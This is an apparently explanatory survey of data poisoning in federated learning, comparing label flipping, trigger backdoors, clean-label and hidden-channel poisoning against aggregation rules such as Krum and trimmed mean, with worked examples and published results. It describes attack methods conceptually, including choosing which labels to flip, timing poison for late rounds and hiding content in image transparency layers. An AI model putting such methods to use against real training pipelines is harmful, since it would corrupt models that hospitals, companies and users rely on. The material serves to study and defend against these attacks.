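# Data poisoning attacks in collaborative and federated training: how the types compare

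## How a shared model is trained, and where poisoned data enters

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not hand over. Each party, called a client, may be a phone, a hospital or a company. A client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the clients' results into the next version of the shared model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice recogniser among the products that used the method. It also lists proposed uses in medical records, drug discovery and insurance.

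In data poisoning, someone corrupts training data to make the trained model misbehave. A client in federated learning can corrupt its own data and then follow the training procedure correctly, and normally nobody else inspects that data. The client can change labels, insert a pattern, alter the inputs slightly, or hide content where people do not see it. The effect on the shared model depends on how the server combines the clients' updates.

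### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and a procedure called federated averaging, or FedAvg. FedAvg is still the most widely used rule for combining clients' results, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025).

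Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client trains its copy on its own examples. It takes a small batch, calculates which way the parameters must move to reduce the model's error on that batch, moves them a short step, and goes on to the next batch. After one or more passes through its data it returns the parameters it has arrived at. The server then computes

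new global model = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · wₖ

where wₖ is the model that client k returns, nₖ is the number of examples that client trained on, and N is the total number of examples across the clients in the round.

Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and for one parameter they return 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new value is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.29. The same calculation works on the changes. If the parameter was 0.30 at the start of the round, the clients' updates are +0.20, +0.10 and −0.10, and their weighted sum is −0.01, which again gives 0.29. Some researchers count every client equally, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences. The new value would then be about 0.37. A poisoned client with little data therefore has more influence under equal weights than under McMahan's. Other rules,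 known as robust aggregation, replace the average to limit the influence of unusual updates.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks depends on all the clients starting the round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that read handwritten digits, training the two networks on separate sets of 600 images each. Averaging the two produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, the average made smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone.

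The number of clients depends on whether they are phones or organisations. For models trained on phones, Kairouz and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. The population is so large that one phone may take part only once, so a single poisoned phone may have little effect. When the clients are organisations, there are typically 2 to 100, and most take part in every round, so a single poisoned hospital can contribute to every version of the model.

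### Uneven data, and what changes when nobody pools it

Clients rarely hold the same mixture of data. The text on one person's phone is not a representative sample of what everyone types, and heavy users have more data than light ones. When the mixtures differ, researchers call the data "non-IID" because the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives a small example, a model that sorts doodles from the online game Quick, Draw! into ten classes: line, circle, square, triangle, star, T-shirt, smiley face, sun, cloud and donut. The researchers simulated ten clients with between 1,015 and 1,890 drawings each, so their FedAvg weights range from about 7% to about 14%. Each client has drawings from seven to ten of the classes. Suns make up 35% of one client's drawings and smiley faces 39% of another's, while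 several clients have only 20 examples of some classes. The researchers created this unevenness by drawing each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard source of random shares, with a concentration parameter of 0.35. A smaller parameter makes the shares more uneven.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why honest updates disagree. A client with few examples calculates a noisy update. Clients with different mixtures of data also have different errors to correct, so their updates move the parameters in different directions even without noise. In experiments, the size of this second effect depends on how the data is divided among clients. Some studies give each client only two of the ten handwritten digits, which is extreme, while others divide a handwriting collection by writer, which is more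 realistic. The division matters when interpreting a poisoning experiment, because a strange update stands out less when the honest ones already vary widely. For this reason, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list uneven data among the conditions that make poisoning easier.

Parties can also collaborate by pooling their data in one place. In ordinary datacentre training, as Kairouz and colleagues describe it, any machine can read any part of the dataset, and the operator can shuffle the data and distribute it evenly. Somebody can therefore open a poisoned image, compare it with others and delete it. In federated training, the image stays on one client's disk and affects other participants only through that client's update, which also reflects the rest of the client's data. A contributor to a pooled dataset usually supplies the poison once, before training starts, whereas a client that takes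 part repeatedly can watch the global model change and adjust its data as training proceeds. In peer-to-peer schemes, which have no server, participants exchange models directly, so the connections between them determine who receives which models.

### How researchers classify the attacks

In model poisoning, a close relative of data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training procedure or with the update itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that data poisoning applies to every kind of learning, while model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where clients send in model updates directly. A client can send any update it could have produced by training on wrongly labelled data, without doing that training. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) points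 out that model poisoning therefore includes wrong-label poisoning in the federated setting.

Data poisoning is still worth studying separately because it requires less access. Someone who can slip files into a hospital's archive may have no access to the training software. But many published attacks combine data poisoning with direct tampering with the model update, and Zhang and colleagues class these as hybrids. In a typical hybrid, the attacker trains on pictures that contain a planted pattern, then multiplies the resulting update before sending it so that it outweighs the others in the average. The success rate of such an attack is weak evidence of how well the pictures would have worked alone.

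Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack changes its answers only on a chosen minority of inputs. Kairouz and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, because a targeted attack on a feature that occurs in every test example has the effect of an untargeted one. They also use "backdoor" for targeted attacks generally, including one that makes a model classify every green car as a bird. NIST uses the term more narrowly, for a response to a particular pattern, called the trigger, which the attacker puts into the training examples and later into the inputs the model is meant to misclassify.

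Attacks also differ in how the poisoned data is labeled. A wrong-label attack gives inputs labels that don't fit them, while clean-label poisoning uses labels that look correct to a human reader. NIST gives malware detection as a natural case of clean-label poisoning, because attackers can submit files but antivirus tools assign the labels. A federated client often controls its labels as well as its inputs, so keeping the labels correct is usually a choice.

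### One drawing, poisoned four ways

Take a single drawing of a circle from the doodle task, stored on one client with the label "circle".

In label flipping, the attacker leaves the drawing of a circle unchanged but changes its label to "donut". Circle is then the source class and donut the target class. Perifanis and Pavlidis have the malicious client relabel every circle in its training data this way. Local training then adjusts the parameters so that round outlines score higher as donuts. Attackers can also pick wrong labels at random or reverse the class numbering, so that class 2 becomes class 7 in a ten-class task numbered from 0 to 9.

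A backdoor needs a mark on the picture. In the same study, the attacker picks a fifth of the client's training drawings, all of them non-donuts, turns a fixed pattern of 32 pixels in the bottom-right corner white, and changes the label to "donut". The altered drawings include stars, suns and circles, so only the mark reliably predicts their new label. Once the model has learned this, the attacker adds the mark to a new drawing and expects the answer "donut". The model's answers on drawings without the mark should stay the same.

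In clean-label poisoning, the attacker slightly alters the pixels of a circle image but leaves its label as "circle". In one version, he first picks a donut image that he wants the trained model to misclassify. He then adjusts the circle image until the model's internal representation of it is close to that of the donut, though a person still sees a circle. Training on the altered image teaches the model to label similar representations "circle", so it is likely to classify the chosen donut as a circle too. Feature poisoning is a simpler, related attack that changes chosen input values directly, such as one column in a table of network traffic, where hardly anyone can tell by eye whether the data looks natural.

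Hidden-channel manipulation exploits the difference between what software displays and what it passes to the model. Suppose the client stores the drawing in a format with a transparency layer, which records how opaque each pixel is separately from its colour. An image viewer combines the two, so a fully transparent pixel shows only the background, whatever its colour. If the software that prepares pictures for training discards the transparency layer and keeps the colours, a person can see a circle while the model receives a donut. The label "circle" then looks right to the person but is wrong for the model's input. NIST reports that some researchers instead hide faint triggers with steganography, the craft of concealing messages in ordinary-looking files. In that case, the person and the model receive the same pixels, but the person does not notice the change.

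These methods can overlap. An attacker can plant a trigger without touching any labels, or store the trigger in a hidden channel.

### Where someone could notice, and who

Evidence of poisoning can appear in the data files, in the update a client sends, or in the behaviour of the finished model. The four parties involved have different access to these three places. The table follows Kairouz and colleagues' account of that access and assumes ordinary federated training with a central server.

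| Party | A client's data files | That client's update | The global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client itself | Yes | Yes | Yes, in rounds it joins |
| Other clients | No | No | Yes, in rounds they join |
| The server | No | Yes, unless secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates | Yes, in every round |
| A user of the finished product | No | No | Its answers; also its parameters if the user has full control of the device |

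Whether poisoned data is visible depends on who can open the files. A white mark in the corner of a doodle is obvious to anyone who looks at it, but the attacker may be the only party with access to the file. Clean-label and hidden-channel attacks are designed to hide the poison from a person inspecting the files. This helps when the data is pooled, or when an outsider has planted pictures in the archive of an honest client whose staff might look through them. It gives no direct advantage against a server that never receives the files, since that server cannot see a crudely flipped label either.

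The server works from the updates, which carry traces of the clients' data because they are calculated from it. Perifanis and Pavlidis took the update from one training step on five sketches and recovered four of the five labels with a simple rule, and all five with a tuned one. The drawings they reconstructed looked like typical members of each class and not much like the client's own. A server may therefore learn roughly what kinds of things a client holds without being able to check whether a given label is true.

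Anyone who has the global model, including other clients, can test its behaviour. But a test shows only how the model treats the inputs tested, and a tester who does not know the trigger will probably not include it. The server can test the model on its own collection of examples, or send it to clients that took no part in training and ask how well it does on their data.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

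Nearly all the experiments use two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the model gets right. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked test cases for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. An untargeted attack has no chosen answer, so the usual measure is how far clean accuracy falls.

The denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack. The doodle study has 5,000 test drawings, 500 from each class. For label flipping, Perifanis and Pavlidis count how many of the 500 clean circles the model classifies as donuts. For the backdoor, they add the trigger to the 4,500 drawings that are not donuts and count how many the model classifies as donuts. They leave out the real donuts because "donut" is the right answer for them. Both figures need a baseline because a model makes some of these mistakes without any attack.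 With no attack, the model classified 3 of the 500 circles as donuts, an ASR of 0.6%.

A high ASR can accompany a much smaller drop in clean accuracy. In an invented example on the same test set, an honest model gets 4,850 of the 5,000 drawings right, a clean accuracy of 97%, including 490 of the 500 circles. After a label-flipping attack, it calls 400 circles donuts and gets only 95 circles right, with everything else unchanged. The ASR is 400 out of 500, or 80%, but clean accuracy falls only to 4,455 out of 5,000, or 89.1%, because circles are a tenth of the test set. In a task with a hundred equally common classes, losing one class entirely would lower clean accuracy by at most one point. Breaking accuracy down by class would reveal the damage, since accuracy on circles fell from 98% to 19%.

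A backdoor can leave even that breakdown looking normal. Suppose the model still gets the same 4,850 clean drawings right, but calls 3,600 of the 4,500 drawings donuts once they carry the trigger. The ASR is again 80%. Clean accuracy is still 97% overall and 98% for circles, and no other class has changed, because none of the clean drawings contains the trigger.

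## What theory says about poisoned data in an average

A client that follows the training procedure can influence the shared model only through the gradients its data produces. For each parameter, the gradient gives how fast the model's error rises as that parameter increases. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. For the last layer of a classifier, the gradient has a short formula that separates the effect of a wrong label from the effect of an altered input.

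### How one poisoned example moves the last layer

The earlier layers of a network turn an input into a list of features, h. The last layer has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies each row by h to get a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. Let e_y be a list with a 1 in the position of the label y and 0 everywhere else. Under the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label, the gradient for the last layer is

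(p − e_y)hᵀ

This is a table with one row per class, and each row is h times the model's error on that class.

Suppose a doodle model with only three classes gives a drawing of a circle the probabilities 0.7 for circle, 0.2 for donut and 0.1 for star. If the label is "circle", the rows of the gradient are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 times h. If an attacker has changed the label to "donut", they are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1 times h. The difference is 1, −1 and 0, and it would be the same for any other probabilities. In general, changing a label from a to b shifts the gradient by

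(p − e_b)hᵀ − (p − e_a)hᵀ = (e_a − e_b)hᵀ

The length of this shift is √2‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of the feature list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Only the rows for the two classes change. Some defences look for traces of this, including LFighter, which clusters the clients' gradients.

The gradient from correctly labeled data shrinks as the model learns, but the shift caused by flipping a label doesn't. In the example, the gradient's length is 0.37‖h‖ with the right label and 1.07‖h‖ with the wrong one. Averaging dilutes the shift. If a client holds a tenth of the data and flips half of its labels, and ‖h‖ is never more than H, the average gradient for the last layer moves by at most 0.1 × 0.5 × √2 × H, or about 0.07H.

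Altering the input changes both p and h. If the new values are p′ and h′ and the label stays the same, the shift is

(p′ − p)h′ᵀ + (p − e_y)(h′ − h)ᵀ

The shift is small if the alteration barely affects the features. It can be large if the altered circle has the features of a donut, which is the aim of the clean-label attack in the previous section. The length of the shift is at most √2(‖h‖ + ‖h′‖), so it has a fixed limit only if the software or the network limits h′. A trigger attack usually changes the label as well, which adds (e_a − e_b)h′ᵀ. This extra term contains the features of the marked drawing, so training links the new label to the mark.

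Hidden-channel manipulation produces the same gradient as a visible donut labelled "circle", so a server that receives only updates cannot distinguish the two.

These formulas cover one example, one training step and one layer. In the layer below, flipping a label changes the gradient by the difference between the two classes' weight rows, and each earlier layer multiplies that difference by its own weights, so the change has no comparable fixed limit. In federated averaging, the first poisoned step also makes a client's model differ from an honest copy, so its later gradients differ even on correctly labelled examples. The length of a shift doesn't determine the damage either, because shifts in different directions can cancel, while small shifts in the same direction add up.

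### Four rules that replace the average

Researchers designed most robust aggregation rules for "Byzantine" clients, which may send the server anything. An example with one parameter and five clients helps show what these rules do with poisoned data. Four clients are honest and send updates of 1, 1, 1 and 9, which average 3. The client that sends 9 has rare data, perhaps the only good collection of some class. The fifth client has poisoned data and sends −1, which lowers the plain mean to 2.2.

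Krum, from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), picks one client's update and ignores the others. With n clients, of which at most f are malicious, the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the rule assumes at least 2f + 3 clients, so five are just enough when one is malicious. If three honest clients send 1, a fourth sends 9 and the attacker sends −1, each update of 1 has two neighbours at distance zero and scores 0. The −1 scores 8 and the 9 scores 128, so Krum returns 1.

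The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean also sorts them, but discards the f smallest and f largest and averages the rest. Since both work one parameter at a time, the result may be a combination that no client sent. Here the sorted values are −1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, and both rules give 1.

Centred clipping starts with a guess and measures how far each update is from it. It reduces any difference larger than a set limit to that limit, then adds the average of the differences to the guess. It can repeat these steps from the new guess. With a starting guess of 0 and a limit of 2, the clipped differences are 1, 1, 1, 2 and −1, so the first result is 0.8. A second pass gives 0.96, and further passes approach 1.

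| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 1 | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1 | 2 |
| Centred clipping, two passes | 0.96 | 2.04 |

The plain mean is closest because the other rules discard or shrink the update from the honest client with rare data. Those rules do protect the model from extreme values. If the fifth client sent −1,000, the plain mean would be −197.6, while Krum, the median and the trimmed mean would still give 1. The direction of the attack also matters. Trimming would help if the fifth client sent 10, because the trimmed mean would be 3.67 and the plain mean 4.4.

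Krum's original guarantee requires honest updates to resemble one another. In the form given in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, with five clients and one attacker, 18 times the variance of the honest gradients must be less than the squared length of their average. The four honest updates above fail this condition, because their variance is 12 and their average is 3, and 18 × 12 = 216 is far more than 3² = 9. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that, with n clients and f attackers, the squared error of a slightly modified Krum is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest updates' average squared distance from their mean. The multiplier is 8 in the example and would still be 6 with no attackers, because Krum uses only one client's update, however many clients are honest.

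### Why the plain mean can do best against wrong labels

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the plain mean can have this advantage in training as a whole. In their setting, all clients hold the same number of examples, and each sends one message per round, a running average of its recent gradients. A fraction δ of the clients have poisoned labels. These clients can change any number of their labels, but they leave the inputs unchanged and follow the procedure.

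The result depends on two quantities. The heterogeneity ξ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. The disturbance A is the largest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and that average. In the five-client example, ξ is 6 and A is 4. The proof also makes the standard assumptions that the honest clients' loss has a lower bound, that its gradient changes smoothly, and that the random choice of examples adds only limited noise.

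A is bounded because a wrong label can change a gradient only by a limited amount. Peng and colleagues show this for softmax regression, which has only the last layer and takes the raw input as h. With K classes and inputs that are never negative, such as pixel values, A is at most 2√K times the greatest length of any client's average input. The same limit applies to ξ. If every honest client holds a single class that no other honest client holds, ξ also has a minimum that grows with the length of the inputs, so A and ξ are of the same order. With nine honest clients and ten classes, the constants in these bounds still allow A to be nearly eight times ξ, although the two were close in the experiments.

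The error is the average squared length of the honest clients' overall gradient during training. When it is zero, no small change to the model would help the honest clients. After many rounds, the remaining error is at most a constant times δ²A² for the plain mean and at most the same constant times ρ²ξ² for a robust rule. ρ describes the rule's worst error in a single round, as a multiple of the honest clients' spread.

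The plain mean is off by δ times the distance between the average poisoned update and the average honest one, which is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in the example. The error of a robust rule depends on how much the honest clients differ, because the rule cannot distinguish rare data from poison. With one poisoned client in five, no rule can guarantee a ρ below one third. In the example, the median and the trimmed mean both have an error of exactly one third, or 2 out of 6.

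An algorithm that does not know which clients are honest cannot avoid some error. The server would receive the same five numbers if the −1 came from an honest client and the 9 from the attacker, but the honest average would then be 0.5. Peng and colleagues prove that no such algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². When the data is uneven enough that A is at most of the order of ξ, the plain mean's upper bound matches this lower bound. They therefore call the plain mean order-optimal, meaning that its guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible.

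The table gives the bounds for that very uneven case, with constants omitted. It includes FABA, a rule that repeatedly discards the update farthest from the current average. In the five-client example, FABA would discard the 9 and return 0.5.

| Rule | Order of the remaining error | With 10% of clients poisoned | With 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.09ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² | 0.56ξ² |
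| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.10ξ² | 0.30ξ² |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020ξ² | 9ξ² |
| Lower bound for any rule | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.09ξ² |

With few poisoned clients, the trimmed mean and FABA also match the lower bound, so the theory clearly separates them from the plain mean only when many clients are poisoned. The figures for the rules are upper bounds, so a rule with a higher figure does not necessarily do worse in practice. In the proof for centred clipping, the clipping limit is based on the honest clients' spread, which a real server does not know. In the five-client example that limit would be 24, so nothing would be clipped and the result would be the plain mean.

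Peng and colleagues ran experiments with ten clients, one of them poisoned. They trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one attack, the poisoned client changed each label b to 9 − b. In another, it changed each label to the one with the lowest probability under the current model.

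When all clients had the same mixture of data, the plain mean was clearly the least accurate rule in softmax regression. With moderately uneven data, FABA and LFighter were the most accurate in that task. When each honest client held only one class, all the rules lost accuracy. The plain mean lost the least in every task, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks.

Peng and colleagues also varied the Dirichlet concentration parameter, using the small network on MNIST. The plain mean performed best at 0.01 for every strength of attack, and at 0.03 for all but the strongest. Both values split the data among clients far more unevenly than the 0.35 in the doodle study. At 0.01 the plain mean was best even when the "poisoned" client flipped no labels. Part of its advantage there arises because the robust rules lose information from honest clients, even without an attack.

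The theorem does not cover attackers who alter inputs or multiply their updates, because either can make A much larger. It also covers only one gradient-based message per round, whereas clients in federated averaging may train for many steps before sending an update. The error is averaged over all the honest clients' data, so, like clean accuracy, it is a poor measure of a targeted attack's success rate.

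### When poisoned data can replace a forged gradient

An attacker who can invent whole examples is much less limited. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied personalised federated learning, in which each participant keeps a personal model and helps train a global one. Training minimises each participant's error on their own data plus a penalty for the distance between the personal and global models. Each participant sends the server the gradient of that penalty, which pulls the global model towards their personal one.

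If an attacker can steer the global model to a target by sending forged gradients that settle down over time, then there is also a poisoned dataset that brings the model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The proof requires a convex loss, so that any local minimum is the best possible, and it requires that a participant with enough data can make their personal model match whatever model produced the labels.

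The attacker first works out the forged gradient g that would hold the global model at the target. When the penalty is λ times the squared distance between the personal and global models, a personal model at the target minus g/(2λ) produces that gradient. The attacker then invents inputs, labels them with this personal model and trains normally. In linear regression, a single invented example is enough, but with N participants its input must grow in proportion to N and its answer in proportion to N². A simple outlier check could catch such an example. The attacker can instead use ordinary-sized examples, but the number needed grows with N².

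In a test on MNIST, ten honest participants held 6,000 images each. The attacker used 2,000 poisoned examples to make the model label each digit as the next one, with 9 becoming 0. The poisoned examples were random patterns near the boundaries between classes, where labels carry the most information, and some of their pixel values were outside the valid range. An attack restricted to valid pixel values was as effective but needed significantly more examples.

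The gradient attack depended on the squared penalty. When Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced it with the unsquared distance, which limits each participant's pull to λ, the attack no longer took over the model.

The equivalence does not extend to whole deep networks, where many settings of the parameters compute the same function. It can apply to the last layer if the earlier layers are fixed and the attacker can create an input with any chosen list of features. An attacker who only changes labels on existing pictures cannot do this.

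### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can change only labels can still choose carefully which ones to flip. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, considered an attacker who sees the current model and the honest gradient in every round. The attacker can write to a fraction k of the data and flip at most a fraction b of the labels in that portion, so at most a fraction kb of all labels is flipped.

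The aim is to make the poisoned gradient point as little as possible in the direction of the honest one. Let Δ be the honest gradient for the last layer, with one row Δ_c for each class c. Flipping an example from a to b shifts the gradient by (e_a − e_b)hᵀ, which reduces the overlap with Δ by an amount proportional to

⟨Δ_b, h⟩ − ⟨Δ_a, h⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For each example, the attacker finds the class b that makes this difference largest. They then flip the examples with the largest positive differences until the budget runs out. Each flip contributes separately to a plain mean, so this choice is exactly optimal for the round. It need not be the best choice for damaging the final model.

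El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with data divided evenly among the clients. Flipping chosen labels generally reduced accuracy more than flipping the same number at random, and flipping only a small share of labels had a measurable effect. For a given number of flips, the attacker often did more damage with access to more of the data, because there were more examples to choose from.

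The flips were also hard to detect from the size of the updates, because the attacker's gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones. One likely reason is that a model that is still unsure makes errors of similar size whichever label it receives. If it gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1, p − e_y has the same length for every label, so a flip changes only the gradient's direction.

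The label-flipping attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, although the derivation assumes a plain mean. On a two-layer network, it did almost as much damage as Little-is-Enough, in which malicious clients send forged gradients a few standard deviations from the honest average. The comparison favors label flipping in one respect, because it matches the share of flipped labels to the share of malicious clients. A label attacker who flips only some of the labels within reach therefore has access to more of the data than that share. The trimmed mean also removed only 10% of the values at each end, while the attacks corrupted up to 45%.

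### How attacker power and uneven data reconcile the results

In the five-client example, whether the plain or trimmed mean is closer to the honest average depends on the poisoned value and on how much the honest clients differ. If the poisoned client sends x instead of −1, the plain mean is off by 0.2 × |x − 3|, while the trimmed mean is off by 2 for any x of 1 or less. Within that range, the plain mean is closer when x is above −7, and the trimmed mean is closer when x is below −7. Suppose instead that the honest clients have similar data and send 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1. The trimmed mean is then off by only about 0.03 when x is low, and the plain mean is closer only if x is above about 2.83.

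Peng and colleagues' attacker can only supply wrong labels, which limits how far it can pull a plain average, and their result requires very uneven data. In the 2022 equivalence result, the attacker can invent inputs and build a personal model far from everyone else's, so the pull has no such limit. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker only flips labels, but does so efficiently. The plain mean can still be order-optimal given their results, because even the best possible guarantee can allow a large loss of accuracy.

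If poisoned data can be completely arbitrary, robust rules have the best guarantees. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) that with f poisoned clients out of n, no method in a broad class can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n) · ζ²/μ. ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A trimmed mean combined with running averages of the gradients achieves an error of the same order, even when the malicious clients send forged gradients, so it is optimal in this setting. Peng and colleagues reached a different result, that the plain mean is optimal, because their proof allows the attacker different powers.

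The 2024 paper also compares poisoning whole clients with poisoning part of every client's data. If b of the m examples at every client are corrupt, the extra error is on the order of (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² measures the variation among examples within a client. The error from wholly poisoned clients depends on the differences between clients, so when those differences are large, corrupting one hospital's entire archive is worse than spreading the same share of bad records across all hospitals.

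Whether the attacker can react during training also matters. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the 2022 equivalence covers only plain averaging. For n clients, f of them malicious, they analyzed a robust rule that averages the n − f updates with the least spread. They studied its instability, which is how much the model's loss can change when one honest example changes. An unstable model may do worse on new data. For convex losses, poisoned data adds instability proportional to f/(n − f). When at least a third of the clients are malicious, forged updates can add instability of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)). For 7 malicious clients out of 15, the two expressions are 0.88 and 2.65.

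This gap exists partly because poisoned clients commit to a dataset before training, while clients that forge updates can watch the others and change their behaviour. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker falls between the two, since every update comes from real images but the labels change from round to round. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a client prove that its updates come from the dataset it committed to, without revealing the data. A client held to fixed labels could no longer flip different labels each round, but it could still commit to a dataset poisoned from the start.

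## Experiments on wrong labels

An attacker can flip labels without knowing anything about the model or changing the training software. The experiments test how much damage this does and whether a server can identify the attacking clients from their updates.

### Random, inverse and source-to-target flips

Zhang and colleagues distinguish random flips, inverse flips, which reverse the class numbering, and flips from one source class to one target class.

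A simplified case shows why random flips are weaker. Suppose a model learns to give each kind of picture its most common label in the combined training data. With ten classes, random flips spread the wrong labels over nine alternatives, so the right label stays the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. Inverse and source-to-target flips give a class the same wrong label every time, so that label becomes the most common once more than half are flipped. The doodle study fits this pattern, since Perifanis and Pavlidis found that flipping the labels on circles failed unless the attack relabelled most of them.

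Khalil, Shakya and Liu (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Data-Driven Education*, tested random label flips on two tables of student records. One of three clients had about half its training labels flipped. On the smaller table, with 395 students, they measured recall, the share of a class's examples that the model gets right. The recall of a random forest fell from 0.88 to 0.86 in federated training and from 0.94 to 0.59 in ordinary training. Two other kinds of model barely changed in either setting. Khalil and colleagues conclude that federated learning was more resilient, but part of the gap may be due to dilution, because two of the three federated clients had only correct labels, whereas the ordinary model may have trained on data with half its labels wrong.

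Source-to-target flips suit an attacker who wants the model to miss a particular kind of input. In *BRFID* (2026), a study of federated intrusion detection, one of three clients relabels attack traffic as benign. The shared model is a forest of 300 decision trees, 100 of which come from the malicious client.

### How many malicious clients, and when

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, measured source-to-target flipping early and in detail. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Fifty clients held equal random shares of the data. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients and averaged their models with equal weights. Malicious clients relabelled all their source-class examples as the target class. The table shows the loss of recall on the source class in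 percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Malicious clients | Dog → cat (CIFAR-10) | Trouser → dress (Fashion-MNIST) | Shirt → T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42 | 43.4 |

A single malicious client out of 50 had almost no effect. With 40% malicious, the model recognised no dogs, although 60% of the dogs in the training data still had the right label. The simple majority rule therefore understates the danger for neural networks. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The drop was small partly because a model that predicts "cat" more often also gets more cats right. With 10% malicious clients, recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs and rose by 3.0 for cats, while the other eight classes together changed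 by less than 0.2.

An attacker would have trouble predicting which pair of classes is most vulnerable. Without poisoning, the model misclassified 200 dogs as cats and only 16 aeroplanes as birds. Yet when 40% of participants were malicious, relabelling aeroplanes as birds lowered recall by 73 points, slightly more than relabelling dogs as cats did.

The timing of the attack mattered as much as the number of malicious clients. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually ended with normal recall. When they took part only after round 75, recall dropped in rounds that included several of them and rose again in rounds with fewer. The finished model's recall on the source class was therefore lower when the last round included at least one malicious client than when it included none, by an average of 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 points on Fashion-MNIST.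 For coats relabelled as shirts, recall was 51.5% with a malicious client in the last round and 89.6% without one.

An attacker can exploit this by being available when others are not. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that Google's Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, so fewer honest phones are available during the day. When they made malicious clients more likely to be selected in late rounds, recall fell by more than 20 points when at least 10% of all clients were malicious.

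They also proposed a way to identify the malicious clients. The server takes from each update only the last-layer parameters that feed the source class's output. It collects these over many rounds, puts them on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most. The malicious and honest updates formed separate groups when plotted along the first two directions, even when only 2% of clients were malicious. A server that does not know the source class must repeat the analysis for every class. The evidence consists of plots to be read by eye, with no cut-off or error rate. Every client also had the same mixture of data.

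### When the attacked class is rare

A targeted attack is harder to notice in overall accuracy when the class it targets is small. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) gives an extreme example from centralised training. Its dataset has about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. A small neural network classified the vehicles from spectrograms of the recordings. The attack relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. Averaged over three training runs, the model then classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

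A short calculation shows how little overall accuracy can reveal. Let βₖ be class k's share of the test set and rₖ the recall on that class. Overall accuracy is

A = Σₖ βₖrₖ

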